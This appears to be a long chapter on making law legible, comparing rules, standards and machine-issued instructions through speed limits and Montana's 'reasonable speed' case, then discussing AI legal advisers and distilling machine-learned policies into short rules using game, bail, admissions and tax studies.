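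A test that measures only accuracy can miss how much work people have to do. Lage and colleagues asked participants to put accuracy before speed, and the number of lines and new concepts affected how long they took but had no clear effect on accuracy. If the ministry gives people unlimited time, they may score equally well on a long ruleset and a short one, even if the long one takes them three evenings. Asking people how difficult they found the rules is easier than timing them, and in these experiments the ratings followed the times closely. But participants earned more per hour if they finished quickly, which may be why they rated slow questions as more difficult.

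The ministry should mark the answers against the program's decisions. If it marks them against the published rules, people will get credit for wrong predictions wherever the program departs from those rules. Someone outside the ministry should choose the households for the test, since staff who know the questions in advance could write a leaflet that covers little else.

Wrong answers are also worth reading one by one. If 30 people make 30 different mistakes about lodgers, the rule may be too complicated. If they all make the same mistake, the wording is probably misleading, and the ministry can rewrite the sentence and test it on new people.

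## Choosing between general rules, standards and individual machine instructions

People sometimes predict a system badly because of the form its rules take, and rewording the rules will not fix that. A legislature that wants safe roads can set a limit of 70 miles an hour, which is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set off. It can tell drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed, which is a standard, because somebody has to judge each case as it arises. Or it can have a machine send each driver a speed limit for each stretch of road, which is a micro-directive, because it commands one person in one situation.

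Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules typically take more work to create, because lawmakers have to settle their content in advance, while standards take more work to use. If the law requires a "reasonable" speed, each driver has to work out what that means, and a court has to work it out again in each case it hears. People who can easily find out how a rule applies to them are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted.

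Suppose surveying a road and setting a numerical speed limit costs $90,000 more than writing a standard that requires a "reasonable" speed, but the standard costs drivers, police and courts an extra three cents per journey in thought and argument. The numerical limit becomes cheaper overall after 3 million journeys. A road with 10,000 cars a day would reach that total in 300 days, but a farm track with ten cars a day would take more than 800 years.

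Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. "Drive at no more than 70" is a simple rule, and a table of 500 limits by vehicle weight, weather and hour would be a complex one. Standards vary in the same way, from a single word to a long list of circumstances for a court to weigh. So an agency whose rules are too long can write fewer and cruder rules instead of using vague language, though these rules will fit some cases badly.

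Automation changes the usual trade-off between rules and standards, because a camera cannot fine anyone for driving unreasonably until programmers have defined "reasonable" as a number. The government has then done the work of writing a rule, but unless it publishes the number, drivers still have to guess, as they would under a standard. There is rarely a good reason not to publish it. If the threshold depends on rain and traffic, a roadside display can show the current figure.

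Governments may also keep laws vague to hide weak enforcement. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) analyses states that cannot afford to enforce all their laws. If the limit is 70 and nobody stops a driver doing 80, she learns that the state is not enforcing it. If the law only requires a reasonable speed, she cannot tell whether the police are absent or think 80 is fine, so she may slow down anyway. Vagueness can thus increase compliance, and the paper extends the same logic to complexity. Cheap cameras make this tactic less necessary. It is also hard to reconcile with legibility, since it works only while people are unsure what the law allows.

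### Montana's "reasonable" speed limit

Montana has regulated driving speed with both a standard and a numerical limit. *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, from the local radio station KMPT, recounts that the state had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until 1974, when a national limit of 55 mph took effect, and returned to the earlier standard in 1995.

One morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, in daylight, on a dry road with almost no traffic. The officer ticketed Stanko, and two juries convicted him. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three and struck down the state's speed standard as unconstitutionally vague.

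The officer thought 85 mph was too fast for that road, but did not say what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name one either. When a judge asked him at what speed someone in a new car, on a clear, dry and quiet interstate, could be sure of obeying the law, he replied that it depended. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgement. The statute listed factors for them to consider, including traffic, brakes, the car's weight and the slope and width of the road, but gave no weights. The majority observed that a proper answer would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which is normally a job for highway engineers.

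Chief Justice Turnage dissented, arguing that drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. That argument is weakened by the fact that for about half of those years drivers had a numerical national limit to follow. Justice Regnier's dissent is stronger. He pointed to steep hills, sharp curves, frost damage and farm vehicles that might appear without warning, and concluded that 85 mph was clearly unreasonable there, even if other speeds were open to doubt. A vague law can be clear in extreme cases, but judges who had the whole trial record disagreed about whether this was one, so drivers would probably have disagreed too.

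Lawyers usually treat this uncertainty as a defect they tolerate for the sake of flexibility. Shiffrin (2010) describes the values at stake as treating like cases alike, making law accessible and warning people before punishing them.

Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, thinks this view underrates standards. He defends an Ohio "reasonable speed" statute that came before a court in 1917, arguing that it respects drivers' capacity to judge for themselves. For example, a driver who meets fog slows down without needing a numerical speed limit.

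Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn recalling that Montana's standard made him adjust to conditions and drive more consciously than he ever had. When the state introduced a limit of 75, he began to treat 75 as a minimum, even at night or in the rain. This is one man's memory, and the standard's invitation to drivers to use their own judgement may also have influenced Stanko's idea of a reasonable speed.

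People apply a standard to themselves before officials apply it to them. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016), Waldron later accepted that the two judgments may be hard to align, and that standards work best where there is good reason to expect them to agree. His defence of standards depends on this condition, and Montana had little reason to expect agreement because it had 190 officers and no shared guidelines.

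A machine would at least apply the standard to every driver in the same way, but its results might differ from every driver's own judgment. Officials can measure this with a prediction test like the housing ministry's, showing drivers a road and asking which speeds the system would punish. If drivers are nearly always right, the standard is working as Waldron wants, but if they are often wrong, the government should publish numerical speed limits.

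Montana's legislature combined numerical rules with a general standard. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023), the limit is 80 mph on interstates outside the larger urban areas, 70 by day and 65 by night on most other roads, and 25 in urban districts. Even below those limits, drivers must keep to a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. Someone fined for doing 60 in heavy rain could still complain, as Stanko did, that this standard is vague. But the four limits are easy to learn, and on a clear, dry day with no special hazard, drivers can use them to answer the question that the Attorney General could not.

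### A command for every driver

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Casey and Niblett (2017) expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would use predictions to translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every possible situation. When someone faced a legal choice, a machine would send them the command that applied.

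Suppose the goal is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and travelling time. At v miles an hour, a mile takes 1/v hours, so if an hour of the driver's time is worth w dollars, the mile costs w/v dollars in time. Suppose the machine predicts from past crashes that accidents cost av³ dollars a mile on average, where a depends on the road, the weather, the car and the driver. The total cost of a mile is

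C(v) = w/v + av³

This is lowest where its slope, −w/v² + 3av², equals zero, which gives

v = (w/3a)^(1/4)

If the best speed is 70 on a dry road and rain doubles *a*, the best speed falls to 70/2^(1/4), or about 59. The driver sees only the number 59 on the dashboard.

The command suits the conditions, as a standard should, and is as easy to follow as a rule. It also depends on w. If the machine is set to weight a surgeon's time at four times everyone else's, it will tell the surgeon to drive at 99 on the same dry road. A legislature that enacted only the words "balance safety and speed" would have left that choice to whoever set w.

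The best argument for micro-directives is that the law can grow without people having to learn more of it. With 20 yes-or-no facts about the road, weather and driver, the catalogue for one stretch of road could hold more than a million commands, but the driver would still read only one number. Nobody would need ten hours a year to keep up with amendments, because the dashboard would always be current. Commands could even help people who would never read the rules, however clearly they were written. Someone who has never heard of a housing benefit will not look up its rules, but they would notice a message saying that they qualify and have until Friday to apply.

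In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Yeung (2021) criticise individual machine instructions, but they have no fundamental objection to a "legal satnav", an app that would deliver such instructions, for drink-driving. Police officers can enforce a blood alcohol limit with a breathalyser, but the limit is not much use to drivers as a guide. Alcohol affects people differently, so the limit is too strict for some and too lenient for others. A law against driving when impairment makes it "unduly dangerous" would match the purpose exactly, but officials would have to guess how impaired each driver was. A machine that detected impairment from the way someone was driving could avoid both problems.

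Others would personalise much more of the law. Endicott and Yeung cite Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, who wrote about personalising negligence law in 2016. Negligence law requires people to take as much care as a reasonable person would. That single standard is crude for both a nervous beginner and a rally driver, and data about each driver could be used to set individual standards. Porat and Lior Strahilevitz would also personalise the rules for distributing the property of people who die without a will. Researchers would ask volunteers how they wanted to leave their property, analyse the volunteers' data, and infer the wishes of dead people with similar data.

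### Acting for oneself, and planning ahead

Endicott and Yeung reply that making a will is a personal act, and that a correct guess about what the person would have wanted cannot replace it. If a machine sent your uncle a gift because your data suggested that you were fond of him, he would have no reason to thank you. They apply the same argument to marriage, imagining couples who learn from a phone alert that they are now married. In their view, the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. They accept software that drafts a will or suggests a partner, because the person can ignore it.

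Porat and Strahilevitz's proposal applies only when someone dies without a will, so it is far from marriage by algorithm. Endicott and Yeung also object to this more modest proposal, arguing that inheritance laws may justly aim to provide for children or keep a family in its home, whatever the dead person preferred. Neither argument applies to speed limits, since people don't express their personality by choosing how fast to drive past a school.

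Their other principle, that a government should be able to give reasons for what it requires, applies to traffic as much as to wills. If its commands come from patterns that a machine found in data, the government's only real decision is to make people obey the machine. Endicott and Yeung conclude that a society run mainly in this way would have management instead of law. The objection is strong when nobody can explain the model. It is much weaker if the legislature has debated and published the formula, the value of w and a table giving a for each kind of road. A million commands that all follow from one published page are closer to an ordinary rule that takes some calculation to apply.

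Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, describe the version without the published page. People receive instructions all day from a system so complex that nobody can explain how it reaches them, and prosecutors use any ignored instruction as evidence against the person who ignored it. Penney and Schneier also worry that this body of law would never stop growing. Although growth alone would not trouble a driver who reads one number at a time, it would trouble a voter who wanted to know whether the system sends people from poor districts by slower roads, because each person sees only their own commands.

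A command that arrives only when a person must act is also too late for many decisions made in advance. Suppose a nurse is considering renting a flat 50 miles from her hospital. With a fixed speed limit of 70 mph, she knows the drive will take at least 43 minutes. If a machine sets her limit for each trip instead, she has to sign the lease before she knows what the limits will be. The drive would take at least 51 minutes if the machine set a limit of 59 mph on wet days, and at least 75 if it lowered the limit to 40 mph next winter for safety.

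For someone planning a move, a promise that the speed limit on her new road will stay between 55 and 70 for the next three years would be more useful than any number of forecasts of the machine's instructions. That promise is a general rule, and the machine could still adjust the limit within it. Casey and Niblett's catalogue might also help her, because it is supposed to cover every situation in advance, and she could look up the limit for a wet Monday in January. But a plan with ten yes-or-no uncertainties has 1,024 versions, and she may not think of the one that matters. The answer could also change after she moves.

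People also use general rules to predict how others will behave. A parent deciding whether a child may walk to school relies on a limit of 25 that binds every driver, and could not see a private limit on each dashboard. If the machine gives one car a limit of 59 and the next a limit of 70 because the drivers' reaction times differ, the drivers may surprise each other. A variable limit on a public sign is therefore usually better than a personal one, even if it fits each driver less closely.

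### An adviser that knows all the law

A less radical proposal would keep general law and give everyone an assistant to explain it. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the law professor John McGinnis summarises an article he wrote with Steve Wasick. They argue that better computerised legal search favours standards because it reduces their main disadvantage, uncertainty. McGinnis imagines a car app that predicts from past decisions what speed a court would consider reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day. Such an app would have given Montana's drivers notice of what the law required.

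The app could not have given drivers much certainty if past decisions had been as scattered as the Attorney General's answers suggest. Suppose officers' ideas of the highest reasonable speed on a road are spread evenly between 70 and 90. A perfect app could tell a driver that three-quarters of officers would object to 85, but not which officer the driver will meet. To be sure that no officer would object, the driver would have to stay at 70, so the strictest officer would in effect set the limit. Searching past decisions is most useful where courts have decided many similar cases consistently, and in those areas the standard has already become something like a rule.

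The app could also make the standard less flexible. If nearly all drivers followed the app, few new cases would reach a court, and its predictions would still be based on old judgments about old cars and brakes. McGinnis values standards because they evolve as judges apply them to new facts, so this would remove part of the benefit he wants to keep.

Even a low error rate matters to someone who asks an adviser many legal questions. Endicott and Yeung quote the legal scholar Benjamin Alarie's claim that machine learning can predict, with more than 98 per cent confidence, which workers Canada's Tax Court would treat as employees and which as independent contractors. They say they do not know why he claims this, or quite what it means. Suppose it means that 98 per cent of answers are right, and that the same holds for other legal questions. If errors are independent, someone who asks 20 questions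 a year then has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer. Over five years the chance rises to 87 per cent.

Whether a model's errors are tolerable depends on the question. A wrong answer about returning a television does little harm, but a wrong answer about the deadline for an appeal can lead to someone losing their home. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. People who read a rule themselves misread it in different ways, but if a million people consult one model that misapplies the definition of "household", everyone with a lodger may get the same bad advice. But a shared mistake is easier to notice and correct than many separate ones, provided somebody is collecting complaints.

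Better models will make fewer legal errors, but they still need the facts. A claimant may ask whether she qualifies for a benefit and leave out her lodger because she doesn't know that lodgers matter. A good AI adviser would prompt her for this information, but only if she consulted it, and she won't consult it about a rule she doesn't suspect exists. An adviser that monitored everything she did could alert her without being asked, but it would considerably reduce her privacy.

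She would probably also bear the consequences of bad advice. Crawford worries that a person who follows official guidance may still lose in court, and this worry applies at least as much to an app. A legislature could protect people who follow an official adviser, but it might hesitate to do the same for users of every private app.

Access would be unequal too. If 95 per cent of a million claimants have a good adviser, 50,000 people still face the ruleset without one, and many of them are likely to be old, poor or unable to read the language well. Their position could get worse, because a legislature feels less pressure to keep the law short once most voters have an assistant, and those without one would face a longer code than they do now. People who can pay for a better adviser may also find exemptions that a free one misses.

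Long reliance on an adviser could leave people unable to manage without it, as many drivers with a satnav never learn the way. An agency can check for this by repeating its prediction test, with the adviser switched off, after people have used it for several months. For most rules a poor score would not matter much, because people can wait until the service is working again. It would matter for rules that people have to apply in less time than it takes to type a question, such as who has priority at a junction.

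The adviser may also have a conflict of interest. A driver for Uber or Lyft might ask the company's own app whether the law treats him as an employee. The company would save money if he believed he was an independent contractor, and he would have no easy way to tell a biased answer from an honest one. A government adviser has a different conflict, since the same government collects the fines. If it kept a record of everyone who asked how fast they could drive past a certain camera, people would soon stop asking. Claimants and drivers would be safer with a choice of advisers that are independent of both the agency and the companies involved, keep questions confidential, and quote the provision they rely on so that others can check the advice.

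An assistant with these protections can spare people from memorising most of the rules on tax deductions, building permits or consumer rights. People would still need to know a few core rules for quick decisions, and enough about the rest to recognise when to ask. They would also need some knowledge from other sources to be able to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Advice about 66 steps, and cars that cannot speed

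Even a perfect AI adviser would not simplify the law it explains. In *Can AI help us to humanize government?*, the American lawyer and writer Howard (2026) discusses America.gov, a new service that combines data from about 29,000 federal websites to help people with tasks such as changing their address across several benefit programmes. He doubts that adding a language model to a mass of complicated rules will do much good. He once found that disciplining a pupil in New York City could involve 66 legal steps and considerations. An assistant could guide a teacher through these, but the teacher would still have to deal with them all.

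Howard also thinks that Americans would revolt against automatic enforcement, since almost every driver would get a speeding ticket. People tolerate many strict rules because officials overlook small breaches. If officers ignore anyone doing less than 75 in a 70 zone, the limit in practice is 75, and a camera that fines people at 71 lowers it even though the written law stays the same. A government should therefore decide which limit it wants to enforce before it automates enforcement.

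Howard's remedy is to use AI to find needless complexity and replace it with simpler frameworks that responsible officials apply with judgement. The first half is attractive, and he quotes the public administration expert Stephen Goldsmith's remark that opening a restaurant should no longer take 12 permits. The second half raises the Montana problem. A shorter law that depends on an inspector's judgement is easier to read, but the restaurant owner may not be able to predict what the inspector will want. Howard says studies find that training and workplace culture, not detailed rules, make workers safer, but he does not name the studies. Judgement seems to suit a teacher who sees a pupil every day better than an officer who meets a driver once.

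A government could also require a device that holds every car to the speed limit, so that drivers need neither advice nor judgement to comply. Some legal theorists see such control as a threat to law itself, and William Lucy has written of the "death of law". In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2025), Ződi and Bódig caution against exaggerating how new it is. Modern states already regulate buildings, vehicles and industrial processes through detailed technical requirements that settle most questions in advance and leave less to argue about in court. Even when a device takes away the driver's choice, the law still guides the people who design, install and supervise it.

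The article deals with technology that makes violations impossible or impractically difficult, such as golf carts that cannot leave a set path, and leaves aside systems that predict legal decisions. It therefore applies directly to speed limiters and only by analogy to micro-directives. It is a useful correction because it draws attention to who needs to know what. Car makers would have to learn the technical rule for limiters, while drivers would have to know how the car will behave, especially where the law has exceptions. Montana, for example, lets drivers exceed the limit by ten miles an hour to overtake on a two-lane road in a designated passing zone. A driver who relied on that exception and discovered halfway past a lorry that the limiter did not include it would be in danger.

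The comparison with building codes is less reassuring when a trained model produces the commands. Engineers can read even a long technical requirement and argue that it is wrong, but they cannot do that with a number whose origin nobody can explain.

### Matching the form to the situation

The choice depends mainly on how much time people have, how far ahead they need to plan, and whether they judge cases the way the system does.

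| Situation | Suitable form | Example from the roads |
|---|---|---|
| Many people act quickly and rely on each other's behaviour | A short general rule | A limit of 25 in towns |
| Conditions vary, and people and officials judge them alike | A standard below a fixed limit | Slowing down in fog |
| Danger changes faster than people can see it | A machine's command within published bounds | A lower number on a sign before an icy bridge |
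| The rules are long, but people have time to look them up | General rules, with an adviser to help | Moving an unusually wide load |
| Specialists build the equipment that controls what people can do | A technical rule for the makers and a plain notice for users | A speed limiter |
| The decision should be the person's own | A general legal power, with no inferred preferences | Leaving a car to someone in a will |

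A general rule, a standard and a machine instruction can all apply to the same journey. A driver might know the limit of 70 by heart, slow down for fog without any instruction, and obey a sign that shows 40 before a bridge. The sign should also show the word "ice". A driver who knows the reason can also slow down on the next bridge, which may have no sign, and can report the first sign as faulty if it still shows 40 in July.

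## Turning a machine-learned policy into rules people can follow

A trained model may make better decisions than any rule officials have written, yet be impossible to explain to the people it governs. An agency can still use such a model through distillation, in which staff study how the model behaves, write a short explicit rule that makes much the same decisions, and put that rule into force instead.

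Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, trained an AI system to share out a common resource in an online game. They worked out roughly what the system was doing, wrote a short rule to imitate it, and had people play under the AI system and under the rule. The study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, appeared in *Nature Communications*.

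### A field of flowers

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units, shown to them as flowers in a field. In each round a "manager" divides flowers among the players. Each player returns some to the field and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned flowers grow by 40 per cent, so returning 10 adds 14 to the pool. The pool cannot exceed 200 units or recover once it reaches zero.

If the manager hands out the whole pool R and the players return a share s of it, the next pool is 1.4sR. The pool holds steady when 1.4s = 1, so the group must return about 71 per cent and can keep about 29 per cent. One player can earn more by keeping more, but if everyone does so, the pool soon empties.

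The researchers first wrote some simple managers, all based on one formula:

share of player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C

Here cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round and C is the total all four returned. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal share, so a player who returned nothing receives as much in the next round as one who returned everything. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned. A player who returns nothing then receives nothing, so they have nothing to return and receive nothing in any later round. The mixed manager used w = 0.5.

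The AI manager, or allocator, needed far more practice than human volunteers could provide, so the researchers recorded 537 games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. The networks used the latest offers, everyone's last contributions and the size of the pool to predict what a person would return. The allocator then practised on these simulated players by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward, which was the total that the four players kept.

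In experiment 1, 160 new groups of four people played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each manager.

| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | 65% | about 36% |

Players under the allocator earned about 150 per cent more than players under the proportional manager, the most productive of the simple managers. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the allocator and just under 0.4 under the proportional manager.

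### From the allocator to a short rule

The numbers inside the allocator's neural network reveal little about how it makes decisions, so the researchers experimented on it. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, describes how they gave the allocator false figures for the size of the pool while it managed simulated players. The allocator behaved much like the proportional manager when they understated the pool by 90 per cent, and shared more equally when they overstated it.

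In the games, the allocator often cut players off, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer. Its offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned before, which suggests that the offers encouraged players to contribute. Some of that link is automatic, since players can't return more than they receive.

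The short rule keeps only the effect of the pool's size. It uses the same formula as the simple managers, but w now rises as the field fills:

w = (R/200)ᵏ

The researchers tried 101 values of k on the simulated players, from less than 0.01 to almost 150, and chose 22, which earned the players the most.

Suppose the pool holds 190 flowers and the players last returned 0, 10, 10 and 20. Then w = 0.95²² ≈ 0.32. The equal part of the formula gives everyone about 15 flowers. The manager divides the remaining 128.5 in proportion to contributions, giving none to the player who returned nothing, 32 to each player who returned 10, and 64 to the player who returned 20. The totals are about 15, 47.5, 47.5 and 80. In a real game, the players would have had to return more to bring the pool up to 190, such as 0, 34, 34 and 68, but the manager would divide the flowers in the same way because only the proportions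 between contributions affect the shares.

| Flowers in the pool | w | Share of a player who returned nothing | Share of a player who made half of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 83.8 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 74.9 |
| 100 | 0.0000002 | almost 0 | 50 |

The game accepted only whole flowers, so a player with less than one could return nothing. Setting (R/200)²² × R/4 equal to 1 gives R ≈ 169. Below that level, a player who returned nothing in the last round cannot rejoin. This late forgiveness was key to the rule's success in the simulations, because players who came back to a tiny share could not play properly.

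### How people fared under it

| Experiment | Groups of four | Managers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 per manager | Short rule, allocator, proportional | The short rule and the allocator both earned players more than the proportional manager, with no significant difference between them. The short rule produced the least inequality. |
| 3 | 80 per manager | Short rule, retrained allocator | The allocator earned players slightly more. The short rule produced less inequality. |
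| 4 | 40 per manager | Retrained allocator, proportional | Groups played three games in a row. The allocator earned players more in all three. |

Forty groups are too few to rule out a small difference in experiment 2. The retrained allocator benefited from simulated players based on 990 games, but the researchers still needed twice as many groups to detect its advantage.

The short rule may have led to more equality than the allocator partly because the allocator's only goal was to raise total earnings. In simulations, adding a penalty for inequality made the allocator share more evenly but lowered total earnings. The allocator also sometimes cut off players who had just returned a lot, which an official would find hard to defend to those players. The short rule can do this only when the pool has nearly run out.

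In questionnaires after experiments 2 and 3, players judged the short rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the retrained allocator. They were also keener to play under it again, even though the allocator earned people more. But players under the short rule had read that the manager would tend to give to everyone when the field held a lot of flowers, and would favour those who had returned the most when it held few. Players under the allocator had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the rule. Each player also rated only the manager they had just played under, so nobody directly chose between the two.

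Testing the short rule with the vague message, and the allocator with a summary of its typical decisions, would help separate the two effects. Separating them matters less to an agency, because one of the main reasons to adopt a short rule is that it can be explained. An agency usually chooses between a rule with an explanation and a model without one, which is what the experiment compared.

The explanation also omitted the exponent and the number of flowers that counted as "a lot". A player who saw 150 flowers in a field that holds 200 might well have expected forgiveness, but would have received 0.07 of a flower. A prediction test would have revealed such misunderstandings. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that other functions could do the same job. A single cut-off, with equal shares from 190 flowers upwards and proportional shares below, would be much easier to remember and is worth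 testing.

Experiment 4 left out the short rule, so it is unclear how well the rule would work once players had several games to learn it and to find out when they could get away with returning nothing. Understanding a rule does not help people much if the rule gives them poor incentives. The proportional manager, for example, did badly in that experiment despite a very full explanation. Its players read that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 per cent, and that one person could gain by keeping more, but their earnings still fell between the first game and the third.

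### The procedure in general

An agency could follow similar steps with other models. Suppose a housing ministry has a model that ranks families for emergency flats.

1. Probe the model. Staff change one fact at a time in test cases, including facts that should not matter, such as a surname, and record how the ranking moves.
2. Propose a form. Someone decides what kind of rule families could learn, such as points for overcrowding, illness and time spent waiting.
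3. Fit the numbers. A computer searches for the points that give the best results on past or simulated cases.
4. Test the rule on people. The ministry finds out whether families can predict its results, and whether they behave differently once they know it.
5. Measure the loss. The ministry compares the outcomes with those of the model and of its current practice.

The last comparison needs all three, because a rule that falls short of the model may still be a large improvement on what the agency does now. The share of the model's benefit that a short rule keeps is

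(short rule − current practice) / (model − current practice)

Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) studied Danish university admissions in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*. They used national records to predict which students would complete their degrees, and scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random student who graduates above a random student who does not. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Ranking by average school grade within each programme scored up to 64.6 per cent, logistic regression (a weighted sum of a student's grades and other facts) scored 68.5, and the most advanced neural network scored 69.6. The weighted sum therefore achieved (68.5 − 64.6)/(69.6 − 64.6), or 78 per cent, of the network's improvement over ranking by grades. It is longer than a grade average, but an applicant with the published weights could check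 the result on a calculator.

Once the ministry has chosen a short rule, it has to use that rule to make the decisions. If it published the rule but kept using the model to decide cases, and the two agreed in 97 per cent of 100,000 cases, 3,000 families would get decisions that contradicted the published rule.

### Points for bail, rates for tax

Sometimes an agency can skip the complex model and fit a short rule directly to its records. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, did this for American judges, who decide whether a defendant can await trial at home or must first pay bail. Their method has three steps: select a few facts that predict the outcome, use regression to give each a weight, and round the weights to whole numbers. Using part of a set of 165,000 cases of non-violent offences, they produced this table:

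| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 8 and is released. A 22-year-old with the same record scores 12 and faces bail. A 60-year-old who has missed ten court dates scores 10 and is also released. Anyone who finds that absurd can point to the line of the table they would change. Jorgensen considers missed court dates a fairer basis for prediction than age, because defendants can control whether they attend court but not how old they are.

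The judges released 69 per cent of defendants without bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 84 per cent, while the share of defendants who miss court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, did no better with 64 facts than the rule did with two. The researchers had to estimate how some defendants would have behaved if the judge had decided differently. Allowing for facts that judges might have seen but the records left out typically moved the estimates by about half a percentage point, or one point under more extreme assumptions.

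Complex models had a larger advantage on other datasets. Across 22 public datasets, on subjects from credit to cancer cells, rules that used at most five facts had an average AUC of 87 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for random forests that used every available fact.

Rough weights do so little damage because a yes-or-no decision changes only if the error pushes someone across the threshold. Jung and colleagues assume that scores for the two kinds of case, such as people who miss court and people who do not, follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that simplifying adds random error. The gap between the two averages then stays the same while the spread grows, which gives

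AUC of short rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + g))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and g is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the original scores within each kind of case. Even when g is 0.5, an AUC of 92 per cent falls only to 87 per cent.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network to set income tax in a simulated economy where workers gather materials and build houses. The network itself was complex, but it had to express every policy as seven tax rates, one for each income bracket, with the same schedule for every worker. In simulation, its policies improved the product of equality and productivity by 16 per cent over a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

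People can learn seven tax rates, but the network set new ones in each of a game's ten tax periods, so a worker who knew the current rates would have little idea of the next ones. For tests with human players, the researchers used one fixed set of rates from the network. It did about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity in 51 games. In another 60 games, it did better than three alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. The 16 per cent gain comes from the changing version, which was not tested on people and which they would find hard to plan around. Even with fixed rates shown on the screen, players were helped by a running count of how many more houses would be profitable to build.

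Zheng and colleagues also tried setting the rates with a linear formula instead of the network, and the formula did much worse than the other tax systems. A set of rates may therefore be simple even if no simple formula describes how the network chooses them.

Economic theory offers a partial check on such networks. *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the work, reports that the method finds the best tax in one-step economies, where economists can calculate it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that in more complex economies the ranking of tax policies depends on how the designer defines welfare, and may not hold if people respond in ways the simulation leaves out. The simulation leaves out emigration and work for cash, for example, so a short rule distilled from the model would not account for them either.

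### When one pool becomes many

A rule distilled in one setting may need extra conditions in another. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated 50 individuals who each belonged to several overlapping pools. Equal shares drove cooperation almost to zero, while proportional shares kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected members, a trained planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent and the Gini coefficient down to about 0.3.

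Where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the researchers could distil the planner into a rule based on resources, much like Koster's. Where some members had many more neighbours than others, the rule also had to account for connections. It protected members at the edge of the network from poverty, rewarded contributions from those in the middle, and redistributed from the best connected. This rule is still short enough to explain, but a person would have to know their position in the network to use it. The study simulated individuals who copied successful neighbours, so it is weaker evidence about people than Koster's experiments.

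It also found that short rules can help train a planner. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the planner began by imitating the equal, proportional and Koster rules, but none did when it began with only the equal and proportional ones. An agency that has distilled one model into short rules may therefore find the next model easier to train.

### Does simplicity cost fairness?

A short rule treats different people alike, and some groups may lose more from this than others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that such rules give up both accuracy and fairness. They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Applicants with the same qualifications have equal merit regardless of group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have strong qualifications. A simple rule, in their sense, ignores some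 facts about applicants and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same score, which is the average merit of those applicants.

One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 200 applicants with identical grades, 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged, compete for 100 places. Sixty of the advantaged applicants write strong essays, but only 30 of the disadvantaged ones do. Of those with strong essays, 90 per cent would graduate, compared with 50 per cent of the rest.

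| How the college fills its 100 places | Expected share who graduate | Places for disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 68% | 50 |
| Ignore essays and prefer the advantaged group | 74% | 0 |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then draw lots | 72% | 59 |
| Read every essay and admit the strongest | 86% | 36 |

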